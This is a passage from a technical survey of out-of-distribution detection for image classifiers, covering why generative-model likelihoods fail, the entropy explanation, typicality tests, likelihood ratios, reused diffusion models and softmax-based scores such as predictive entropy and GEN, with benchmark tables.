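| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Fashion-MNIST, test | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.833 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. At a difference of 1.075 bits per value, the average house-number image has a log-likelihood 3,302 bits, or about 2,290 nats, higher than the average CIFAR-10 test photograph. A detector that rejects images with low likelihood does worse than chance on this pair of datasets.

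*WAIC, but Why?* (2018) independently reported the same failure. Nalisnick and colleagues also saw it in PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, and in a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses each image into a short code and then decodes it. For Glow, the gap was present throughout training, and averaging five separately trained models barely changed it. Images of a single constant colour had even higher likelihood than house numbers, at 0.589 bits per dimension. When Glow is trained on house numbers instead, it does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 than to house numbers.

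House numbers had slightly lower values of ln p(z) than CIFAR-10 images, as one would hope, but much higher volume terms, which suggested that the volume term was responsible for their higher scores. However, house numbers still scored higher when the researchers trained a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image.

According to an approximation for this version, the gap comes from pixel variance. The two datasets have roughly the same average image, but the house-number images vary less around it. Moving any image's pixels towards mid-grey, which shrinks their variance, also raised its likelihood.

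Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels, which are much the same in all kinds of images. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) links this to lossless compression, where −log₂ p(x) is roughly the length of the compressed file. At the rates in the table, a compressor built on the CIFAR-10 model would need about 1,330 bytes for a CIFAR-10 test image and 917 for an image of a house number. The model has learned regularities that also hold for simpler images, which helps compression but hinders detection.

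### The entropy of a dataset

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021) offer a more general explanation in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*. It concerns the entropy of the distribution the images come from, not the predictive entropy of a classifier.

Let P be the ID distribution, Q an out-of-distribution (OOD) one, and p the density of the trained model. The average log-likelihood of images from Q is the integral of q ln p. Adding and subtracting ln q gives

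E_Q[ln p] = ∫ q ln q − ∫ q ln(q/p) = −H(Q) − KL(Q ‖ p)

The same steps for ID images give −H(P) − KL(P ‖ p). OOD images therefore score higher on average whenever

H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ p) < H(P) + KL(P ‖ p)

Training can only reduce KL(P ‖ p), because H(P) is a property of the data. Even if the model matches P perfectly, OOD images score higher when their entropy is lower than H(P) by more than KL(Q ‖ P).

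A Gaussian example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the ID data have 3,072 independent values, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model matches this distribution exactly. The log-likelihood it assigns to an input x is a constant minus half the squared distance of x from the origin. That squared distance averages 3,072 for ID data. For OOD data with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, it averages a quarter of that, or 768. The log-likelihood is therefore (3,072 − 768)/2 = 1,152 nats higher on average for the OOD data.

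The decomposition gives the same answer. Halving the standard deviation lowers the entropy by 3,072 × ln 2 = 2,129 nats, while the KL divergence is only 977 nats.

A higher average does not mean that most individual OOD images score higher. In a later addition to their paper, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often they do. If the log-likelihood of a random OOD input minus that of a random ID input has a positive mean μ and variance σ², the OOD input scores higher with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². In the Gaussian example, σ² is 1,632, so this probability is at least 99.88% and AUROC is at most 0.12%.

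CIFAR-10 photographs look more complex than images of house numbers, which fits this account. But Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the two terms for real images, because entropy is very hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions.

### Can a perfect model fail?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, blame the trained model instead. They think it reasonable to assume that no sample from the distribution behind CIFAR-10 would ever be a house number. A perfect model would then give every house number a density of zero, KL(Q ‖ p) would be infinite and detection would be perfect. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that this case suggests a poorly fitted model is part of the cause.

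The error can be small by the usual standards. Suppose the ID distribution is uniform over a million images, and a separate set of 10,000 images is OOD. A model that moves 1% of its probability to the OOD set gives each OOD image a probability of 10⁻⁶ and each ID image 0.99 × 10⁻⁶. Every OOD image scores higher than every ID image, yet the average log-likelihood of ID images has fallen by only 0.01 nats, and 99% of the model's samples would still be ID images.

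The entropy explanation also applies to this example. The OOD set has an entropy of ln 10,000 = 9.2 nats, compared with 13.8 for the ID set, and its images can outscore the ID images while taking so little probability from them only because the OOD set is so much smaller. The two explanations are therefore compatible, but they imply different repairs, one to the score and the other to the model.

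Some evidence suggests that the model could be repaired. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to lower the density of particular OOD images, and Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath did the same with PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, while the likelihood of ID images stayed high. The same architectures therefore allow models without the failure on those images, but ordinary training doesn't produce them. Training them this way requires OOD images, as Outlier Exposure does.

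### The typicality test

In the Gaussian example, distance from the origin is enough to distinguish the OOD data from the model's samples, but the OOD data get the higher likelihood. The density is highest at the origin, yet samples almost never fall near it. Each of a sample's 3,072 values adds about 1 to its squared distance from the origin, so nearly all samples lie at a distance close to √3,072 ≈ 55.4. The OOD data lie at about 27.7, where the density is higher but the model almost never generates samples.

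The thin shell around 55.4 is the typical set of this distribution. In general, the typical set contains the inputs for which −ln p(x) is close to the entropy of the model. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this definition into a test for batches of M images:

1. Train a generative model on ID images, and hold some images back.
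2. Estimate the model's entropy Ĥ as the average of −ln p(x) over the training images.
3. Draw many random batches of M images, with replacement, from the held-back images. For each batch, compute the absolute difference between its average −ln p(x) and Ĥ.
4. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these differences.
5. Compute the same difference for a new batch, and flag the batch as OOD if it exceeds the threshold.

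Because the test uses an absolute difference, it flags likelihoods that are too high as well as too low.

Batches help because chance variation in their average shrinks with the square root of M. For a single ID input in the Gaussian example, −ln p(x) has a standard deviation of 39 nats, which puts the threshold at about 101 nats. The OOD data with standard deviation 0.5 differ by 1,152 nats, so one input is enough. But data with a standard deviation of 0.98 differ by only 61 nats on average, and testing them one at a time would flag about 14% of them. With batches of 25, the threshold falls to 20 nats and the test would flag practically every batch.

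The next table shows the percentage of OOD batches that the test flagged. NotMNIST consists of images of letters.

| Model and ID dataset | OOD images | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 |
| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 1 | 1 | 1 |

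The test wrongly flagged at most 5% of in-distribution batches in these settings. An ordinary t-test on the likelihoods did about as well for house numbers, flagging 44% of pairs, so most of the benefit seems to come from checking for likelihoods that are too high as well as too low.

Larger batches cannot fix the failure in the last row, because the likelihoods of letters and clothing overlapped almost perfectly and so had the same average. Glow had the same problem when trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and tested on CIFAR images. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and CIFAR-100 as the OOD dataset, the test flagged only about 20% of batches even at M = 150.

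Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain how such overlaps can arise. The test accounts for the entropy of the ID data but not that of the incoming data. Lower entropy and a larger KL divergence can cancel out, leaving the average likelihood unchanged.

### Single inputs

A classifier usually has to accept or reject each image separately, and its inputs may come from different sources. If a batch contains ordinary photographs and one image of a lorry, flagging the whole batch doesn't identify the lorry. The test can be run on a single image (M = 1), but the decision then depends on only one number.

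Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, describe outliers that a typicality test can miss. In a flow, one version of the test measures how far the length of the latent vector z is from its typical value. In five dimensions, the vector (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0) has exactly the typical length, although its first value is very unlikely. In 3,072 dimensions, the equivalent vector has one value of 55.4 and zeros everywhere else. It passes the test even though the model would never produce it.

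In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) transform each input with a function that turns in-distribution images into white noise. They flag an input as out-of-distribution if the result doesn't look like white noise.

Osada and colleagues keep all of z and measure reconstruction error. In theory, inverting a flow recovers any image exactly, but rounding errors grow for images unlike the ID data. Before inverting the flow, the method also shifts z in proportion to how atypical its length is, which increases the error further. They report an average AUROC above 95% with ImageNet-1K as the ID dataset, scoring one image at a time.

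Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also question whether the typical set is the right set to accept. Among lists of 100 ones and zeros in which each entry is a one with probability 75%, the list of 100 ones is the most probable, but it lies outside the typical set, which contains lists with about 75 ones. Replacing one of the lists with 75 ones by the list of 100 ones gives a set that is just as small and slightly more probable. Small size and high probability therefore do not single out the typical set. This is a fair criticism of the justification for typicality tests, but it doesn't refute their measured results. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath suggest that the tests work by correcting for errors in the model, which gives some OOD images higher likelihoods than any ID image.

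### Likelihood ratios

Another fix is to compare two models. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) proposed this in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* while working on bacterial DNA, where a classifier trained on known bacteria will also receive sequences from undiscovered ones. The likelihood from a generative model separated the two groups with an AUROC of only 62.6%. This likelihood depended heavily on the share of the bases G and C in a sequence, a general statistic that is of little use for identifying the bacterium.

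They treat an input as a background, such as this share or the smooth areas of a picture, plus a part specific to the ID classes. To isolate the specific part, they train a second model with the same architecture on ID data in which they have replaced a random share of the values, usually 10–20%. The damage destroys the specific patterns but leaves the background statistics. If r(x) is the density of this background model, the score is

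ln p(x) − ln r(x)

If both models capture the background equally well, its contribution cancels in the likelihood ratio. Ren and colleagues report that this ratio detected OOD images significantly better than the likelihood alone.

The ratio also removes the entropy term, as Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out. Averaged over data from Q, it equals

KL(Q ‖ r) − KL(Q ‖ p)

Even when the entropy cancels, detection depends on the background model. In the Gaussian example, a background model with a standard deviation of 2 gives an average score of 977 for ID data and 1,841 for the OOD data with standard deviation 0.5, so the OOD data still scores higher. With a background standard deviation of 0.5, the averages are 2,479 and −977, which is the correct order. The example is a hard case because Gaussian noise has no specific part to isolate, but it shows that the background model has to resemble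 the OOD data in the relevant way.

This is also the main objection of Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath. A likelihood ratio is the best possible test when r is the true OOD distribution, for the same reason that the density ratio was optimal in training with outliers. Another choice of r may do better against other OOD distributions.

They also prove the more general result that any score computed from the true ID density does no better than guessing on some OOD distribution. For example, we can draw points from a two-dimensional standard normal distribution and flip the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs. This empties half of the plane but doesn't change any point's distance from the origin, so the points' densities under the original distribution are distributed exactly as before. A developer must therefore make some assumption about which OOD inputs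 matter.

In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik accept that kind of assumption and defend the likelihood ratio as a principled method. Their framework makes the assumption explicit by treating the second model as a proxy for the OOD distribution, but the assumption may still be wrong.

In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) show how much the choice can matter. They trained VAEs on CIFAR-10 and used CelebA faces at different brightness levels as OOD images. The table shows AUROC in percent.

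| Score | Brightness × 0.2 | Unchanged | Brightness × 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio, background trained with random noise | 1.0 | 33.3 | 87.0 |
| Likelihood ratio, background trained on blurred images | 94.1 | 45.8 | 0.4 |
| Gradient score from one VAE | 95.4 | 77.8 | 97.6 |

The same ratio detects dark faces well but hardly ever detects bright ones, or the reverse, depending on the background model. Ren and colleagues used PixelCNN++ for images, so these results do not directly contradict theirs.

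Choi and colleagues propose the gradient score in the last row. It estimates how much a trained model's weights would have to change to fit a new image, relative to the change that ID images usually require. It needs no second model and only one backward pass per image.

### Correcting for input complexity

A standard image compressor can take the place of the second model. The input-complexity method of Serrà and colleagues compresses the image with a format such as PNG and subtracts the length of the file in bits, L(x), from the negative log-likelihood:

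S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A higher S(x) marks the image as OOD. Suppose the CIFAR-10 model needs 10,600 bits for a photograph of a horse and PNG needs 12,600, while for a house number they need 7,300 and 7,800 (the PNG figures are invented). The scores are −2,000 and −500, so the house number is rated more OOD. The score depends on how many bits the model saves over a general-purpose compressor by having learned from CIFAR-10.

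A file of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−L), so this score is a likelihood ratio with the compressor as the background model. It is open to the same objection as other likelihood ratios, because the distribution implied by PNG may not resemble the relevant OOD distribution. Choi and colleagues also note that the score performs poorly with VAEs.

### What must be trained

Each of these methods normally requires at least one new generative model for every ID dataset. The typicality test, input complexity and the gradient score need only one, plus statistics computed from ID images. The likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues needs two, and they used OOD images from a different source than the test set to tune the amount of noise. Schirrmeister and colleagues instead trained the background model on 80 Million Tiny Images. A developer could reuse such a background model for several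 sets of photographs, but would still need an ID model for each.

*WAIC, but Why?* proposes an ensemble of generative models, which requires training several models instead of one. It scores an image by the average log-likelihood across the ensemble minus the variance, on the theory that the models' likelihoods will vary more for unfamiliar images. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the reported performance.

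### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Training adds noise of varying strength to the training images and adjusts the network to undo it. To generate a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in many steps.

Replacing a flow with a diffusion model does not by itself remove the likelihood failure. Diffusion models can also estimate likelihoods, and the entropy decomposition holds for any model with a density, however it was trained. A better fit reduces KL(P ‖ p) but does not change the difference in entropy between the datasets.

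A detector can avoid likelihoods by adding noise to an input, letting the model remove it and measuring how far the result is from the original. A model trained on ID images should restore familiar content well and replace unfamiliar content with something else. This error has no entropy term, but simple OOD images can still have a low error, because smooth areas are easy to restore whatever they depict. Choi and colleagues saw a similar problem in older models, where VAEs trained on clothing or CIFAR-10 reconstructed handwritten digits and house numbers in high quality. The model can also restore almost any image if very little noise is added, but it loses the details of even ID images if the noise is strong.

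Reconstruction can also show where an image is unusual. In *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* (2025), generative models located the anomalies that had made a liver-segmentation network fail. The paper describes feature-based detectors as accurate and efficient at finding such failures, and suggests using a generative model to mark the region responsible after a detector has flagged an image.

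If a detector relies on a diffusion model having learned the ID images, the developer must train a separate model for each ID dataset, just as with a flow. To avoid this, the developer needs a score that still works when the model has learned from other images.

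## A generative model trained once and reused

*Learning by Erasing* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2022) trained one generative model on ImageNet and reused it with five other in-distribution (ID) datasets without changing its weights. The approach relied on the fact that generative models tend to learn low-level features that many kinds of image share. A VAE trained on clothing can also reconstruct handwritten digits, but one trained on digits reconstructs clothing badly. A model trained on a varied enough collection should therefore be able to reconstruct most simpler images.

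A model can't detect out-of-distribution data if it gives every dataset the same score. When the researchers trained their network to reproduce whole images, the log-likelihoods of all the datasets clustered near zero. The distributions separated once they erased part of each image and trained the network to predict the missing part.

### Predicting the missing centre

The network receives a 32 × 32 image with its central 16 × 16 square removed and predicts the missing pixels from the rest. Three parallel stacks of convolutional layers, with filters 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide, process the visible part, and another layer combines their outputs into one representation. For each pixel, the network outputs a mixture of ten bell-shaped curves over the possible pixel values. A small decoder also turns the combined representation back into an image.

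Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

L = 0.8 Lᵣ + 0.2 Lₑ

The reconstruction loss Lᵣ is the squared error between the visible surroundings and the decoder's version of them, so it trains the network to keep the information it was given. The generation loss Lₑ is the average of −log₂ p over the erased pixels, where p is the probability the network assigned to a pixel's true value. A pixel whose true value had a probability of 1/16 has a loss of 4 bits, compared with 8 bits if all 256 values had been equally likely.

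Detection uses only Lₑ:

1. Erase the centre of every ID image, run the network and record the loss.
2. Turn these losses into a smooth density with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump at each loss and averages the bumps.
3. Do the same for a group of new images.
4. Compute the KL divergence of the group's density from the ID density, and flag the group as out-of-distribution (OOD) if it exceeds a threshold.

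A new ID dataset requires repeating only the first two steps and setting a threshold. Like the typicality test, this procedure flags both unusually low and unusually high losses, but it compares the whole distribution of losses instead of just their average.

### The link to conditional entropy

Xing and colleagues interpret Lₑ as an estimate of H(B | A), the conditional entropy of the erased patch B given its surroundings A. Their derivation is heuristic. It replaces the log-probability of the patch, a sum over its pixels, with an average. It then replaces the equal weights in that average with the probabilities of the pixel values, so that the expression looks like an entropy. These probabilities generally differ from the equal weights, and the formula covers only the observed patch, whereas an entropy averages over all the patches that could have appeared.

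The entropy decomposition from the previous section, applied to the patch, gives a sounder version of the argument. For images from a distribution Q, the average loss is

E_Q[−log₂ p(B | A)] = H_Q(B | A) + E_Q[KL(Q(B | A) ‖ p(B | A))]

The KL term is never negative, so the conditional entropy is a lower bound on the average loss, though not on the loss of each image. The better a model trained on ImageNet predicts images from Q, the closer the average loss is to this bound.

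Suppose the surroundings of a patch always narrow it to two equally likely possibilities in one dataset and eight in another. The conditional entropies are 1 bit and 3 bits, and a perfect model of each dataset would have those average losses. But a model that spreads its probability evenly over eight patches for both datasets has a loss of 3 bits on each, so the detector could not tell them apart. On the first dataset, 1 bit of that loss is entropy and 2 bits come from the mismatch between the model and the data.

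The network also predicts each pixel separately. If a patch is either entirely black or entirely white with equal probability, its entropy is 1 bit, but the best separate predictions give a loss of 1 bit for each of its 256 pixels. Lₑ therefore measures how predictable individual pixels are, which can still help distinguish datasets.

One of the paper's experiments casts doubt on the interpretation. A network trained with Lᵣ alone isn't trained to predict the patch, so its Lₑ should be a poor estimate of conditional entropy. It still separated all eight tested pairs of datasets better than a network trained with Lₑ alone. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and house numbers as the OOD dataset, AUROC was 78.1% with Lᵣ, 62.8% with Lₑ and 99.3% with both. Keeping the information in the surroundings clearly matters, but the derivation doesn't explain why it matters more than learning to predict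 the patch.

### Results on groups of images

The researchers trained the network on ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, for 250 passes through the data, which took 48.29 hours on one graphics card. They compared it with the typicality test, DOCR-TC-M and RF-GM, which all need a new generative model for each ID dataset. DOCR-TC-M and RF-GM compare groups in the latent space of a flow. The table gives each detector's AUROC, in percent, for ranking whole groups of 5 and then groups of 10.

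| ID dataset | OOD images | DOCR-TC-M | Typicality test | RF-GM | Xing and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 100 / 100 | 95.5 / 99.4 | 99.0 / 99.0 | 93.8 / 99.1 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 99.7 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 89.0 / 95.0 | 99.2 / 100 |
| House numbers | CelebA | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 92.0 / 98.0 | 98.9 / 100 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 91.6 / 99.2 | 5.7 / 0.9 | 92.0 / 98.0 | 91.2 / 99.4 |
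| CelebA | House numbers | 100 / 100 | 83.1 / 91.6 | 97.0 / 100 | 91.2 / 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 99.0 / 100 | 98.6 / 99.9 | 88.0 / 99.0 | 99.7 / 99.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 76.0 / 89.0 | 98.6 / 99.9 |

Averaged over these pairs, the reused model reaches 96.1% with groups of 5, behind DOCR-TC-M at 98.6% but ahead of the other two. With groups of 10, it reaches 99.5%, compared with 99.9% for DOCR-TC-M. With MNIST as the ID dataset and clothing as the OOD one, it scores 99.2% with groups of 5 and 100% with groups of 10, but the paper gives no baseline figures for this pair. The claim of comparable performance without retraining therefore holds on these datasets.

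However, the datasets are easy to tell apart. The researchers also ran the test on an entropy calculated directly from each image's pixels instead of the network's loss. With groups of 10, this statistic had an AUROC of at least 99.6% on six of the eight pairs. The network did substantially better only on CelebA and CIFAR-10, raising AUROC from 86.3% to 99.4% in one direction and from 89.6% to 99.9% in the other. Erasing a corner or a side of the image instead of the centre lowered AUROC on these two pairs to between 59% and 65%.

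The choice of training images also matters. The next table gives AUROC in percent for groups of 10, first averaged over all eight pairs and then for one pair.

| Training images | Average | CIFAR-10 against house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.6 | 88.9 |
| House numbers | 91.6 | 96.9 |
| CelebA | 83.0 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.5 | 68.4 |
| ImageNet32 | 99.6 | 99.3 |

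Xing and colleagues conclude that training on more complex data gives better detection. This is roughly right, although training on house numbers worked better than training on faces. Surprisingly, the model trained on CIFAR-10 was the worst of the six at separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers. The decomposition suggests a reason. If the centres of house-number images have lower conditional entropy, their loss should be lower, but a model trained only on CIFAR-10 may predict them poorly. This mismatch would raise their loss back towards that of CIFAR-10. A model trained on the more varied ImageNet may have less mismatch, in which case training on other images would improve detection here as well as avoid retraining.

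### CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100

The method fails when the OOD images differ from the ID images only in their classes. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and CIFAR-100 as the OOD dataset, AUROC was 64.1% even with groups of 10, and 62.2% with the datasets swapped. The method also failed to separate animals from other objects within CIFAR-10, or one CIFAR-10 class from the rest.

Xing and colleagues blame the erasing strategy, because removing the centre of each image does not give the two datasets distinct conditional entropies. On the first pair, the entropy calculated from the pixels had an AUROC of 50.1%, about chance. They suggest using semantic segmentation to find and erase the most informative region of each image instead, but did not test this. A better choice of region might help, but the score would still measure how predictable the region is, so an unfamiliar animal whose body is as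 hard to predict as a dog's would get the same loss as a dog.

### Why groups limit the method

The smallest groups in these experiments have five images, and each group comes from a single dataset. Mixed groups are a problem here, as for the typicality test. If 1% of inputs are OOD and arrive independently, about 9.6% of groups of ten contain an OOD image, nearly always exactly one. The nine ordinary losses then dominate the group's density, so the OOD image can go undetected.

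The method is also unsuitable for a classifier that must respond immediately, because it has to collect a full group of inputs first. It suits tasks such as checking whether a whole delivery of images from a new supplier or camera resembles the ID data.

### Does it need retraining?

Xing and colleagues say their method does not require retraining on a new ID dataset, but Yang and colleagues list it among methods that "require DNNs to be retrained".

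The first statement is correct about what happens when the ID dataset changes. The generative model's weights stay fixed, and the developer only recomputes the losses and their density. The second statement is wrong as worded, because the method neither changes nor uses the classifier. It is correct only in the looser sense that someone has to train a network for detection before anyone can use the method, so a developer who has only a classifier cannot compute Lₑ.

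Xing and colleagues point out that the 48 hours of training is less than the baselines need in total for all the ID datasets. But a developer with only one ID dataset may save no time, unless someone else has already trained the model.

Other labels in the literature are just as ambiguous. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu and Wang, 2024) divides methods into "training-driven" and "training-agnostic" according to whether they may modify or retrain the user's model. By that criterion Learning by Erasing is training-agnostic, despite its two days of training. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) calls its detector "training-free", but its scores come from a diffusion model trained on the ID images. The label is accurate for someone who already runs such a model and wants to protect it from unfamiliar inputs, but someone who runs a classifier would first have to train the diffusion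 model, which is the largest part of the work.

| Method | Trains the classifier for detection | Needs another trained network | Needs new detector training for a new ID dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt Loss | Yes | No | Yes |
| DUO | No | Yes, trained on ID images | Yes |
| Learning by Erasing | No | Yes, trained on ImageNet | No |
| EOOD | No | No | No |

### Later detectors that reuse one model

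In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024) removed the need for groups. Their method, DiffPath, uses a trained diffusion model to move an image towards pure noise in about ten steps. At each step it records the noise the model predicts and how fast that prediction is changing. It reduces these records to six numbers per image, fits a density to the numbers from the ID images, and scores each new image by the density at its own six numbers. Only the fitted density changes with the ID dataset. Xing and colleagues had already used a single generative model for several ID datasets, with groups, although Heng and colleagues believed they were the first to do so.

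With a diffusion model trained on CelebA, DiffPath averaged an AUROC of 93.1% over twelve dataset pairs, close to the 94.5% of the best diffusion method that trains a separate model for each in-distribution dataset. With a model trained on ImageNet, the average was 85.0%. Most of the gap came from pairs that include CelebA, so the choice of training images still affects the result. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, both versions did little better than chance, at 59% and 58%.

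Reusing one model can also distort test results, because every image must be resized to fit the model's input. Enlarging small images blurs them but shrinking large ones doesn't, so the model can separate two datasets by blur alone. When Heng and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images and shrank CelebA ones, the version trained on ImageNet separated them with an AUROC of 99.9%. When they first shrank the CelebA images to CIFAR-10's size and then enlarged both sets, the AUROC fell to 50.2%, which is about chance.

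In *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots*, Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed to run the reused model. They add a little noise to an image, pass it through a frozen diffusion model once and read the activity of one or two internal layers. The score is the activity's average squared deviation from the ID mean, relative to the ID variance. In their main benchmark, they use diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 for three different ID datasets and refit only the means and variances. They define OOD relative to the ID images used to compute these statistics, regardless of which images the diffusion model was trained on.

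Reusing a fixed network does not in itself cause the weakness on similar classes. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, took features from DINOv3, a large pretrained image network, with its weights fixed. They fitted one mean and one covariance matrix to the features of unlabelled ID images and scored each new image by Mahalanobis distance. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, this reached an AUROC of 97.0% for single images. The smallest of the three DINOv3 versions they tested reached 86.4%, so performance depends heavily on the quality of the features.

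They also trained a small diffusion model on the same features. Training takes two minutes for each ID dataset, and the model scored 96.9%, no better than the simple distance. On the harder near-OOD tests for ImageNet-200, the largest DINOv3 with Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 86.5% on SSB-hard and 90.8% on NINCO.

During pretraining, DINOv3 may have learned to distinguish many of the classes later treated as OOD, as with the networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K. This helps a developer whose OOD inputs are everyday objects, but it may not help with specialised images such as medical scans. If the classifier already uses DINOv3's features, the detector adds only a mean and a covariance matrix. Otherwise, DINOv3 has to run on every input as a second network.

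## Entropy scores for a fixed network

Some post-hoc scores need only the trained classifier's output probabilities, so they work even if the developer has no other access to the classifier. Others need the logits, the features or the activity of earlier layers.

### Maximum probability and predictive entropy

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability:

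s(x) = maxₖ pₖ

A network's top class probability can help detect out-of-distribution inputs even when it is not a reliable measure of confidence. One network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. But it usually gave real digits even higher values, so using the top probability to separate digits from noise still achieved an AUROC of 90%.

Predictive entropy uses all the probabilities instead of just the largest. High entropy suggests an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, so the score is −H(p). The predictions (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same maximum probability, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95 nats, so the second gets a lower score, which suggests a less familiar input.

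Maximum probability and entropy can also rank inputs in opposite orders. Suppose a ten-class network splits its probability evenly between two classes for one image. For a second image, it gives one class 0.6 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine. The second image has the higher maximum probability, but it also has the higher entropy, at 1.55 nats compared with 0.69 for the first.

With two classes, entropy and maximum softmax probability rank all inputs identically, so they have the same AUROC and FPR95. The two class probabilities are p and 1 − p, and entropy falls steadily as the larger one rises from 0.5 to 1.

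They also rarely disagree when a network is very confident. If the top probability is 1 − ε, the entropy depends on how the remaining ε is distributed over the other K − 1 classes. It is at least

h(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε)

and at most h(ε) + ε ln(K − 1). For ten classes, a top probability of 0.99 gives an entropy between 0.056 and 0.078 nats, while 0.98 gives at least 0.098. Both scores therefore rank the first prediction as more familiar, however the remainder is distributed. With 1,000 classes, the first range extends to 0.125 nats, so the scores can disagree.

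On small datasets, entropy and maximum probability give similar results. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the KL divergence from the uniform distribution, which ranks inputs exactly as entropy does, and found its results highly correlated with those for maximum probability. In *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026), entropy did better than maximum probability in all six sets of CIFAR-10 results, but only by 0.15 to 0.24 points of AUROC against CIFAR-100 and 0.24 to 0.54 against house numbers. With ordinary cross-entropy training, the AUROC on house numbers had a standard deviation of over 3 points between training runs, far more than the difference between the two scores. Macêdo and colleagues also concluded that entropy does not significantly beat maximum probability on ordinary, overconfident networks.

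Genç and colleagues chose between the two scores separately for each dataset and training loss, using validation images that included OOD ones.

### GEN

Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, changed the entropy formula to make it more sensitive to small probabilities. Their generalized entropy is

G(p) = Σₖ pₖ^γ (1 − pₖ)^γ

where the sum covers only the M largest probabilities, and the detection score is −G(p). For ImageNet-1K they use γ = 0.1 and M = 100.

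A class with probability 0.1 contributes 0.230 to the Shannon entropy, and a class with probability 0.001 contributes 0.007, about 33 times less. The same classes contribute 0.79 and 0.50 to G, so G depends heavily on how many classes have a small but noticeable probability.

GEN and Shannon entropy can rank two images in opposite orders. Suppose the network gives image A probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for two classes and about one in a billion for each of the next 98. For image B, it gives one class 0.95 and spreads the remaining 0.05 evenly over 99 others. B looks more familiar under Shannon entropy, which is 0.43 nats for B and 0.50 for A. A looks more familiar under GEN, because G is 14 for A and 47 for B. GEN's ranking could be useful for ImageNet, where an ordinary photograph may show objects from two known classes.

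GEN leaves out the smallest probabilities because of this same sensitivity. Nine hundred classes with a probability of one in a million each would add 226 to the sum, although together they hold less than 0.1% of the probability. Random variation in such tiny values could change the ranking.

Liu, Lochman and Zach tested six ImageNet-1K classifiers, including the convolutional network BiT and the transformer Swin. The table gives AUROC followed by FPR95, both in percent and averaged over four OOD datasets.

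| Score | BiT | Swin | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 77.0 / 78.7 | 87.6 / 43.4 | 81.6 / 61.5 |
| Shannon entropy | 78.6 / 80.9 | 89.6 / 34.4 | 83.1 / 57.6 |
| GEN | 80.0 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 32.3 | 85.7 / 54.5 |

Entropy has a clearer advantage here than on CIFAR-10, as expected with 1,000 classes, and GEN adds another 2.6 points of AUROC. But on BiT, both entropy scores have a worse FPR95 than maximum probability. The paper says that GEN has the best AUROC of all the post-hoc scores on every architecture, but its results for the transformer ViT are 94.3% for GEN and 94.9% for energy, a score computed from the logits.

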